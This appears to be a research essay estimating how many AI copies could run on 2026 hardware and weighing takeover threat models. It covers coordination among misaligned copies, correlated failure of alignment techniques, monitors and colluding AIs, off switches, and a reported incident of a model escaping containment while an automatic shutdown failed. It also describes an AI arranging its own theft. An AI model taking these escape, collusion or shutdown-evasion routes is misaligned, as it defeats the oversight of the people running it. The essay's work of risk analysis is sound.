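Vermeer's team thought that an AI would fail unless it met all four of these conditions, but found it plausible that somebody could build one that did, perhaps by accident. The conditions don't specify a number of copies, so they don't rule out a small population. However, the last condition is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency, and an AI with a few thousand chips and no factories wouldn't meet it.

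*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that whether an AI could kill everyone is the wrong test, because conquerors seldom do. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that had gained control could then take as long as it liked over anything else. The argument is sound on how few people an attacker may have to kill, and it also means the AI would not have to manage without people. But the Dutch surrendered to a much stronger army that had already invaded, so the example doesn't show how small an attacker can be.

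Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), looked at loss of control directly. It describes four runs of an exercise in which the players acted as senior US national security officials during a huge cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that the attackers were rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but their reason was that the agents had already spread so far through the world's computer systems. The players first needed to find out who was attacking, since the right response to China would not work against a rogue AI.

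## The copy counts in one unit, set against the hardware of 2026

Sable sets out on its own with 2,000 chips, while Karnofsky's developer has several hundred million copies. Multiplying copies by speed converts most of the published figures to human-speed equivalents, which makes them easier to compare. None of these authors calculated the smallest population that could win, so the table's last column matters as much as the numbers.

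| Author and date | Copies | Speed (person = 1) | Human-speed equivalents | Ability assumed | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021 | 100 billion | not given | 100 billion, if at human speed | human level | Illustrative, no calculation |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | about 300 million | 1 | about 300 million | a skilled person working remotely | Illustrative, calculated from assumed training hardware |
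| Cotra, 2022 | hundreds of thousands to millions | perhaps 100 | tens to hundreds of millions | does frontier research unaided | Illustrative, no calculation |
| *AI 2027*, for March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | 6 million | the best human programmers | Scenario, based on a chip forecast |
| *AI 2027*, for September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million | better than the best human researchers | Scenario, based on a chip forecast |
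| Dean, 2025, for the end of 2027 | 1 million | 50 | 50 million | superintelligent | Forecast of what one company could run |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025, Sable's stolen chips | at most about 20 | not given | 20,000 to 60,000 | could prove the Riemann hypothesis | Story |
| Amodei, 2026, one developer | millions | 10 to 100 | tens to hundreds of millions | beyond a Nobel laureate in most fields | Forecast of what one developer could run |
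| Amodei, 2026, the "country" | 50 million | 10 | 50 or 500 million | the same | Illustrative, no calculation |

*AI 2027* has 200,000 copies running at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 6 million at human speed, and 300,000 at 50 times, equivalent to 15 million. Dean's million copies at 50 times human speed are equivalent to 50 million, but his 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027 are equivalent to only about 19 million, because human speed in the scenario is ten words, or about 13 tokens, a second.

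Sable's 2,000 chips produce 200,000 vectors a second. If each vector counts as a word, that matches 60,000 people at 200 words a minute, the human speed Yudkowsky and Soares use, but only 20,000 at the scenario's ten words a second. Davidson's ten tokens a second lies between the two. These definitions of human speed differ by up to a factor of three, so a threefold gap between two rows of the table may come only from the definitions.

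Excluding Christiano and Sable, the figures run from 6 million to 500 million. They are roughly similar mostly because Karnofsky, Cotra, Dean and Amodei all reasoned from the number of copies a developer's hardware could run, not because the four agreed about what a takeover would need.

### Karnofsky's sum with a 2026 training run

Karnofsky's 300 million copies depend on a training run of 10^30 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26, as its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). With Karnofsky's running cost of 10^14 FLOP/s for each copy, the sum becomes:

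10^26 ÷ 10^14 = 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 copy-years

That is a ten-thousandth of the figure in the Cold Takes essay. If training took about 100 days, the same hardware could run a little over 100,000 copies at once.

backslashN (2026) writes in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the limit of 10^26 covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. In the replies, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. He considers 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0, and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for the model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027. Those runs would give about 95,000 and 475,000 copy-years. Karnofsky's figure is about 670 times the larger of these.

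It is also smaller than Dean expected. He predicted that the leading company would finish a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026 and one of 2 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2027. Those runs would give 1.3 million and 6.3 million copy-years, respectively.

The runs are smaller because developers have learned to get more out of each one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, not just more computing power. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

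A small result from Karnofsky's sum means that fewer copies fit on the training hardware, but also that more organisations can afford to train such a model, so it is not reassuring. backslashN draws this conclusion about *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence. The plan calls for publishing new algorithms, on the assumption that governments monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, unmonitored groups of chips might soon be large enough too. Anthropic once supported 10^26 as a starting point for regulation in California, but has recommended a tenth of that since June, according to IT之家.

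### The same sum with every chip in the world

Dean estimates that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they could do 10^22 FLOP/s. If each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, that is enough to run 100 million copies continuously. The compute used in the training run would be enough for 32,000 copy-years.

The two answers differ by a factor of about 3,000 because a training run now uses a tiny part of the world's computing power. Ten million H100-equivalents at full speed could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 2.8 hours, or over 3,000 such runs in a year, but would need more than three years for a run of 10^30 FLOP. The training run was a fair guide to how many copies a developer could run in the case Karnofsky pictured, where the developer had put an enormous amount of hardware into one model, but it is a poor guide for Anthropic in 2026, which owns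 or rents far more chips than one training run needs.

The stock of chips has grown a lot since March 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of them were running by then if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI estimated the sales total from chip makers' earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and press reports.

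No total for the end of 2026 exists yet, but there are two ways to extrapolate one. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would give about 66 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock tripled in 2025, so companies added about 13 million that year, and adding 2.5 times that amount in 2026 would bring the total to about 53 million. The analyst Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million between July and September, in chips that it makes for Google.

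Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need 30 million H100-equivalents at the computing power he assumes per copy. The world's total probably passed that number in 2026, about ten years before the date in his example. But the developer in his example would have to own all of them, and no company owns close to that many.

### One company's share

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked this out from the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity that OpenAI disclosed, and checked it against press reports of what OpenAI spent on renting computers. Anthropic probably had over a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about 5 million, but half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs things like recommendation systems. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's total.

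OpenAI and Anthropic seem on course to increase their computing power about fourfold in 2026, which would bring OpenAI to about 7 million. Dean projected the same figure for his leading company in the first quarter of 2027. The hardware behind the copy counts in *AI 2027* is therefore more or less on schedule, although training runs are much smaller than Dean expected.

Dean's number of copies depends on two other assumptions. He assumes that the company designs its own chip, which reads its memory unusually fast. If the company used Nvidia's new Rubin chips instead, which he rated at 6 H100s for computing and 5.3 for memory speed, the same share of its computing power would produce less than half as much text. He also assumes that the model has 10 trillion parameters. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.x uses only about 450 billion parameters for each token. If a model that small could do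 Agent-3's work, the same chips might run roughly twenty times as many copies.

### What one copy costs to run

Nobody knows how much computation an AI needs to do a person's work, and doubling the assumed amount halves the number of copies that the same hardware can run. The table repeats both calculations, and adds OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025, for four amounts of computation per copy. The first is the amount GPT-5 needs to produce ten tokens a second, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its computation per token. The table assumes that all the chips run at their full rated speed.

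| Running cost of one copy (FLOP/s) | One training run of 10^26 FLOP | OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 10 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^12 (GPT-5 at ten tokens a second) | 1 million copy-years | 570 million copies | 3.3 billion copies |
| 10^14 (Karnofsky) | 32,000 copy-years | 17 million copies | 100 million copies |
| 10^15 (a human brain, central estimate) | 3,200 copy-years | 1.7 million copies | 10 million copies |
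| 10^16 (Cotra's centre for 2020 designs) | 320 copy-years | 170,000 copies | 1 million copies |

Each column falls more than 3,000-fold from top to bottom. The top row comes from a real model, but a GPT-5 token isn't equivalent to a token's worth of human thinking, and a model may produce many hidden tokens for each one its user sees. Ord's hundredfold increase in computation per copy would alone move a developer most of the way from the top row to the third.

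Real chips also run models well below their rated speed. At the 5 to 30 percent that Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI, the 1.7 million copies in the third row become 85,000 to 510,000. Epoch AI's result from the brain comparison, about 100,000 digital workers, falls within that range.

Prices make the uncertainty easier to picture. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole xAI data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second, for up to $15 billion a year. At Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, 300,000 H100-equivalents could run 3 million copies for about $5,000 a year each. At 10^16 FLOP/s per copy, they could run 30,000 for about $500,000 a year each. Both prices are rough, since the deal covers more than 300,000 H100-equivalents and real chips are slower than their ratings. At $5,000, a copy would be cheaper than almost any professional, and its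 owner would want as many as possible. At $500,000, it could replace only very well-paid people. Karnofsky's growth from hundreds of millions of copies to billions needs a price closer to $5,000.

### Estimates of the AI workforce

The newest estimates start from chips and real models instead of brains. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI report. Its estimate begins with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye took the projected shipments of this memory from 2025 to 2027, calculated how many units of a recent Nvidia chip they could supply, and multiplied to get a number of agents.

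Li and Bye found that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models of 2026, or billions running cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion. Even without the cheaper models, the agents could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. Li and Bye warn that the chips may come into use later, because the data centres have to be built first.

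Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers was for OpenAI alone, on its existing hardware. The new estimate covers the whole industry and hardware that factories have yet to make, so the increase between them does not measure a year's growth.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* is a better source for actual growth. Li measured how much agent-type work the world's chips could handle and found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold, while computing power in FLOP/s grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved more at running models than their FLOP/s ratings suggest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) make the same point in *The Epoch Brief* when they introduce the index behind Li's figure. Dividing total FLOP/s by the computing power needed to run one copy, as in the table above, therefore understates how fast the number of possible copies is growing.

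Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects even faster growth. According to *OpenAI和Anthropic拥有的AI劳动力，将超过全人类*, a Chinese news item from 华尔街见闻, he thinks the leading companies' AI workforces are growing tenfold a year. He estimates OpenAI's at 10 million in 2026 and a billion within three years, and expects a single company's AI workforce to exceed the world's population by the end of the decade.

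Going from 10 million to a billion in three years takes growth of about 4.6-fold a year, the rate Li measured for the world's capacity. Tenfold growth would also require companies to take a larger share of the world's chips, or models to run on less computing power. The gains from a larger share are limited. Epoch AI imagines that the two leading companies have 20 percent of the world's computing power, and that theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need the industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars.

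### What the unit leaves out

The AI copies of 2026 can't do whole jobs, though human-speed equivalents count each one as a worker. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the best models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would mark a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average. That doesn't make each copy worth 65 percent of an employee, because a research plan that gets a third of its requirements wrong may save a person time or take longer to fix than starting afresh, depending on how easy the mistakes are to find.

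Although Agent-3 in *AI 2027* codes as well as the best programmers, each copy does less work than one of them would at the same speed. Its 200,000 copies run at thirty times human speed, which makes 6 million human-speed equivalents, but they do the work of 50,000 of the best programmers at that speed, or 1.5 million at human speed.

Companies also use most of their chips for other things. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. To run 17 million copies on its own research, a company would have to stop training models and turn away every customer. The company Dean describes gives research copies only 6 percent of its chips. A count based on all the chips is more accurate for Christiano's scenario, in which the copies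 that serve customers are among the ones to worry about.

A worldwide count of copies combines populations that answer to different companies and governments. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

The biggest problem is that thinking is only part of the work. In AI 2027, all those programmers make OpenBrain's progress on algorithms just four times faster. This multiplier includes the time that experiments take, so the company learns in one week what it would have learned in four without AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project spends 22 percent of its time waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking. If AI does the thinking thirty times faster, the project takes 0.22 + 0.78 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.25 of the original time, so it finishes about four times as fast. If the thinking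 took no time at all, the project would still finish only about 4.5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not calculate their figure this way, but they had the same kind of limit in mind.

In Dean's forecast, the size of the workforce explains little about his multipliers. The table converts his quarterly copy counts and speeds to human-speed equivalents, taking human speed as ten words a second, and lists his multipliers beside them.

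| Quarter of 2027 | Human-speed equivalents | Ability | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 million | superhuman programmer | 4 |
| Second | 9 million | superhuman programmer | 10 |
| Third | 14 million | superhuman AI researcher | 50 |
| Fourth | 19 million | superintelligence | 2,000 |

The workforce grows less than fourfold while its effect grows 500-fold, and nearly all of the difference comes from the AIs' ability to choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. A reader who doubts that ability can make up for slow experiments to this extent has reason to doubt the 2,000 figure and everything in the story that depends on it, even if the company runs every copy that Dean predicted.

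METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. This is similar to the doubling that the scenario gives OpenBrain just before Agent-2 arrives. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and even with access to internal records, researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it added up to.

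## Would the AIs act together, and could people switch them off?

Most of the estimates assume that all the copies would turn against people and that people couldn't turn them off first. If either assumption is wrong, the number of copies overstates the number of enemies. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be a much smaller problem if most of them stayed loyal to the companies running them. There is little evidence on either assumption, but the case that AIs would act together is much stronger for copies of one model than for models from rival companies.

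### Copies of one model

Copies of a single model have the same parameters, so if training has given one copy a hidden goal, all of them have it, and none has to find out whether the others share it. They may still behave differently, because each sees only its own instructions and its own part of the work. A copy that gets a chance to defect can't be sure that the others can defect too.

Copies already work together in large numbers when people ask them to. OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, agents that should have had no contact also left messages for one another in an internal service. These examples are better evidence that copies can coordinate than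 that they would do so against people.

Kokotajlo extends the argument to different models. In September 2025 he asked the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez to imagine one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest models. He said there would then be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. His ranges allow anything from one to fifteen, so the ten is illustrative. Ten flawed training runs would be enough to turn ten million copies against humanity, whereas nobody could turn ten million human employees at once.

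### Do safety methods fail together?

Whether ten training runs would go wrong together depends partly on how alike they are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked at seven techniques for making AI systems do what people intend, and asked whether the same conditions would defeat several of them. They ran no experiments. For each technique, they reasoned from published research about which of seven conditions would give it a real chance of failing:

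- developers won't accept the extra cost or the loss of performance;
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- the model starts pretending to share people's goals early in training;
- AIs collude with one another;
- training on something narrow and harmful, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave in many other ways;
- judging an answer is no easier than producing one;
- the model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

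| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it, out of seven | Is collusion one of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they like | 5 | No |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, following written rules | 6 | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | Yes |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear | Yes |
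| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | 2 | No |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | 2 | No |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear | Unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest techniques. They share five failure conditions, partly because all three fit easily into the way companies already train models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but companies in a race are unlikely to accept their higher cost. Combining debate with representation engineering would be less expensive and would address most of the failure conditions, if the two turn out to be compatible, but a model might still behave differently outside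 training.

Dung and Mai use a simple example to show why it matters whether techniques fail together. Suppose a developer applies ten techniques, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail once in ten cases, so nine of the techniques add nothing.

They call the analysis exploratory, and parts of it are inconsistent. For example, they don't mark iterated amplification as prone to deception or collusion in their table, but they concede in the text that it may be prone to both. A mark in the table means only that the chance of failure isn't negligible, so it doesn't show how often a technique would fail.

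Dung and Mai compared techniques that one developer might combine, so applying their result to rival companies requires a further inference. If the leading companies all rely on human and AI feedback, a condition such as early deception could leave all their models misaligned at about the same time. But it wouldn't give the models the same goals, and those goals could be incompatible. Lifland told AXRP that he was "pretty uncertain" about the correlation between AIs. When Filan asked whether he meant the similarity of their goals or the companies' success in aligning them, Lifland said he meant both.

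### If a third of the copies defect

As an invented example, suppose three companies each run 100 million copies, which together make Karnofsky's 300 million, and each copy has a one in three chance of being hostile. The average number of hostile copies is 100 million whether or not copies tend to be hostile together, but the chance of a disaster depends on how strong that tendency is.

| How the failures are related | None hostile | 100 million | 200 million | 300 million |
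|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy goes wrong independently | almost 0% | almost 100%, give or take a few thousand copies | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Each company's model goes wrong independently | 30% | 44% | 22% | 4% |
| All three models go wrong together or not at all | 67% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

A hundred million copies is about 2 percent of the world's working-age population, which is much further from Karnofsky's "same ballpark" than the 300 million he started with. The other 200 million would not vanish either. If they worked for the defenders, the hostile copies would face twice their own number before anyone counted the humans. In general, if a fraction *f* of *N* copies defects and the rest help people, the hostile side's lead is

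*fN* − (1 − *f*)*N* = (2*f* − 1)*N*

If *f* is one third, the lead is minus 100 million, and it becomes positive only once more than half of the copies defect. If people couldn't tell which copies were hostile and stopped using all of them, they would also lose the 200 million loyal ones.

The formula treats all copies as equally useful, but a hostile third that ran the power grid and the air defences could do harm far out of proportion to its size. This is why Christiano's chain of failures depends on which jobs AIs do. The hostile copies would also choose when to attack, while the loyal copies would still be doing their ordinary work.

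It is hard to picture only a third of one company's AIs turning against humans. Agent-4's 300,000 copies in AI 2027 share the same training, so they would probably be either all hostile or all safe. Cotra's story about Magma and the early part of AI 2027 therefore depend much less on cooperation between different AIs than Karnofsky's final attack does.

### A balance of power

Karnofsky answers the balance-of-power objection by arguing that rival ownership doesn't help if the AIs side with each other. On Cold Takes, he adds that the AIs would have many ways to coordinate, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. He also points out that people in revolutions can quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together.

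This answers the objection that hostile AIs couldn't organise, but it doesn't address the possibility that a rival company's AI would not want to join. An AI that received an email proposing a revolt could report it to its owner, and might gain more trust and resources by doing so.

In Lifland's scenario of three equal companies, the AIs might not cooperate even if all were misaligned. It could also be that only one is misaligned, and the owners of the other two could then use theirs to watch for it. If the others can prove that it is misaligned, it may have to escape at once. If they can't, he thinks it would probably do better to stay, gain control of its own company and later bargain with the other AIs, which could give it much of what it wants without taking over the world. A government could learn very little about how such a bargain would end by counting hostile copies.

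Companies already use AIs to watch other AIs. At OpenAI, monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of models in training and can raise an alarm or pause the work, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026). On 20 September 2026, a research model in a training environment that OpenAI meant to keep offline reached an outside chatbot, and the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

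That is a good sign, but the incident didn't test whether a monitor would cover for a model with the same hidden goal. Collusion would probably be easiest between models with a common origin, but Dung and Mai note that AI feedback works even when the AIs giving and receiving the ratings started as the same model. A monitor trained by a different company using different methods should be harder to draw into collusion, though rivals might not want to show each other their systems.

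### Would AIs leave human property alone?

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, that misaligned AIs might also have selfish reasons not to rob or kill people. He asks why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion, when they could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that afterwards nobody's property would feel safe, and the economy would collapse. If AIs owned property under the same laws as people, an AI that helped to rob humans would have to worry that stronger AIs would rob it next. This holds even if people no longer do any useful work and live entirely on what they own.

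He also doubts that AIs could coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they can't reveal their true strength without losing an advantage, or can't bind themselves to keep a promise. One proposed solution is a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties design together to enforce their deal, much like Consensus-1 in AI 2027. Assadi replies that one party could hide a back door in it, and a less sophisticated party might not be able to check for one. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs overcome this problem easily.

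Assadi says his argument fails if no AI has anyone to fear, either because one AI is far ahead of everyone else or because a group of AIs coordinates so well that its members don't need property law to trust each other. The outcome therefore depends on how fast AI improves. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI improves itself explosively through better software alone, and expects various AIs to enter the economy gradually alongside people. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, makes explosive improvement harder to dismiss, though a doubling falls well short of it.

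Lifland objected to another part of the argument when Filan described it to him. He said that an AI fears being next only if it expects better AIs to come, and that there are limits to intelligence. Filan replied that reaching those limits might take a very long time. Lifland expects that in a fast transition a few actors would settle the future at one moment, before a large society of trading AIs existed. He accepted that the argument makes more sense if progress is slow, which he also finds plausible.

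AIs don't own property today, so the protection doesn't exist yet. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to attack no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that the two sides can build a habit of small, profitable trades. Assadi adds that denying AIs any rights gives them a common grievance, and he compares the result to slave revolts. By his argument, the current lack of rights makes AIs more likely to side with each other. If his plan worked, people would keep their wealth but might still have little say in how the world was run, which is the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

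### The off switch

AIs run on servers that people own, and people could cut the power. Karnofsky agrees that this would hinder hostile AIs but finds it little reassurance. Cutting the power helps only if people notice the danger in time, are willing to do it, and can reach all the copies that matter.

Each of these conditions fails in at least one scenario. Agent-5 shapes what officials hear about it, Christiano's AIs do so much of the work that people can't stop them, and Karnofsky's AIs set up their own headquarters.

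Developers have begun to build ways to switch AIs off. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for models in research, in use by staff and after release to the public. In research, according to 日本時事新聞, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. The system also cuts off the models if it breaks down, so an AI couldn't keep running by disabling it. OpenAI has separate means of taking its public services offline.

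Still, even the most advanced switch depends on someone deciding to use it. In the September incident, the alert came quickly and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. An AI thinking at fifty times human speed, as Agent-4 does, would get through more than five days of thought in two and a half hours, and about half an hour of thought in 35 seconds. That half hour might be enough to carry out an escape planned earlier, though it is little time to plan one from scratch.

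Dung and Mai think nobody can yet tell whether, or when, the current way of training models will make them resist being switched off. They suggest keeping other training methods in reserve, including one meant to produce agents that don't resist.

### From one building to the whole economy

The objection that people could switch the AIs off is strongest while the dangerous AIs are inside one company, where a few managers could stop them all. That is why the scenario in AI 2027 depends on the AIs winning over the people in charge.

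The objection weakens as a model is used more widely, well before AI runs the economy. Once OpenAI's own staff use a model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on alignment, along with automatic filters and monitoring. After public release, it also relies on investigating misuse. So the more widely a model is used, the more its safety depends on alignment techniques, which may well fail at the same time if Dung and Mai are right.

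An economy full of AIs would have thousands of off switches with different owners. A hospital, a bank and an army would each have to decide to do without its AI. If a third of the copies were hostile, people would have to find them before switching them off, perhaps with the help of other AIs.

Some copies may be out of reach much earlier. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies assume China has already penetrated their networks and could take what it really wanted. A developer can't switch off a stolen model running on another government's computers. In a scenario by Steven Veld that Lifland described on AXRP, an AI exploits this by arranging its own theft and making it look like Chinese espionage. Most escaped AIs would be short of chips, as Lifland says, but one hosted by a government might not be. The shortage helps defenders only as long as a few companies hold most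 of the chips and people are willing to turn them off.

Kokotajlo thinks governments could build something like a global off switch as part of an agreement between the United States and China. He expects it to be fairly easy to track where chips are and whether they are on, but harder to tell what they are computing. Inspectors wouldn't have to find every chip, because a small hidden data centre would be weak compared with the rest. Such a switch would work against Karnofsky's AIs, which need huge numbers to win. It would be much less useful against an AI like Sable, which runs its own plans on 2,000 stolen chips and leaves the rest of the work to copies that people have chosen to keep switched on.
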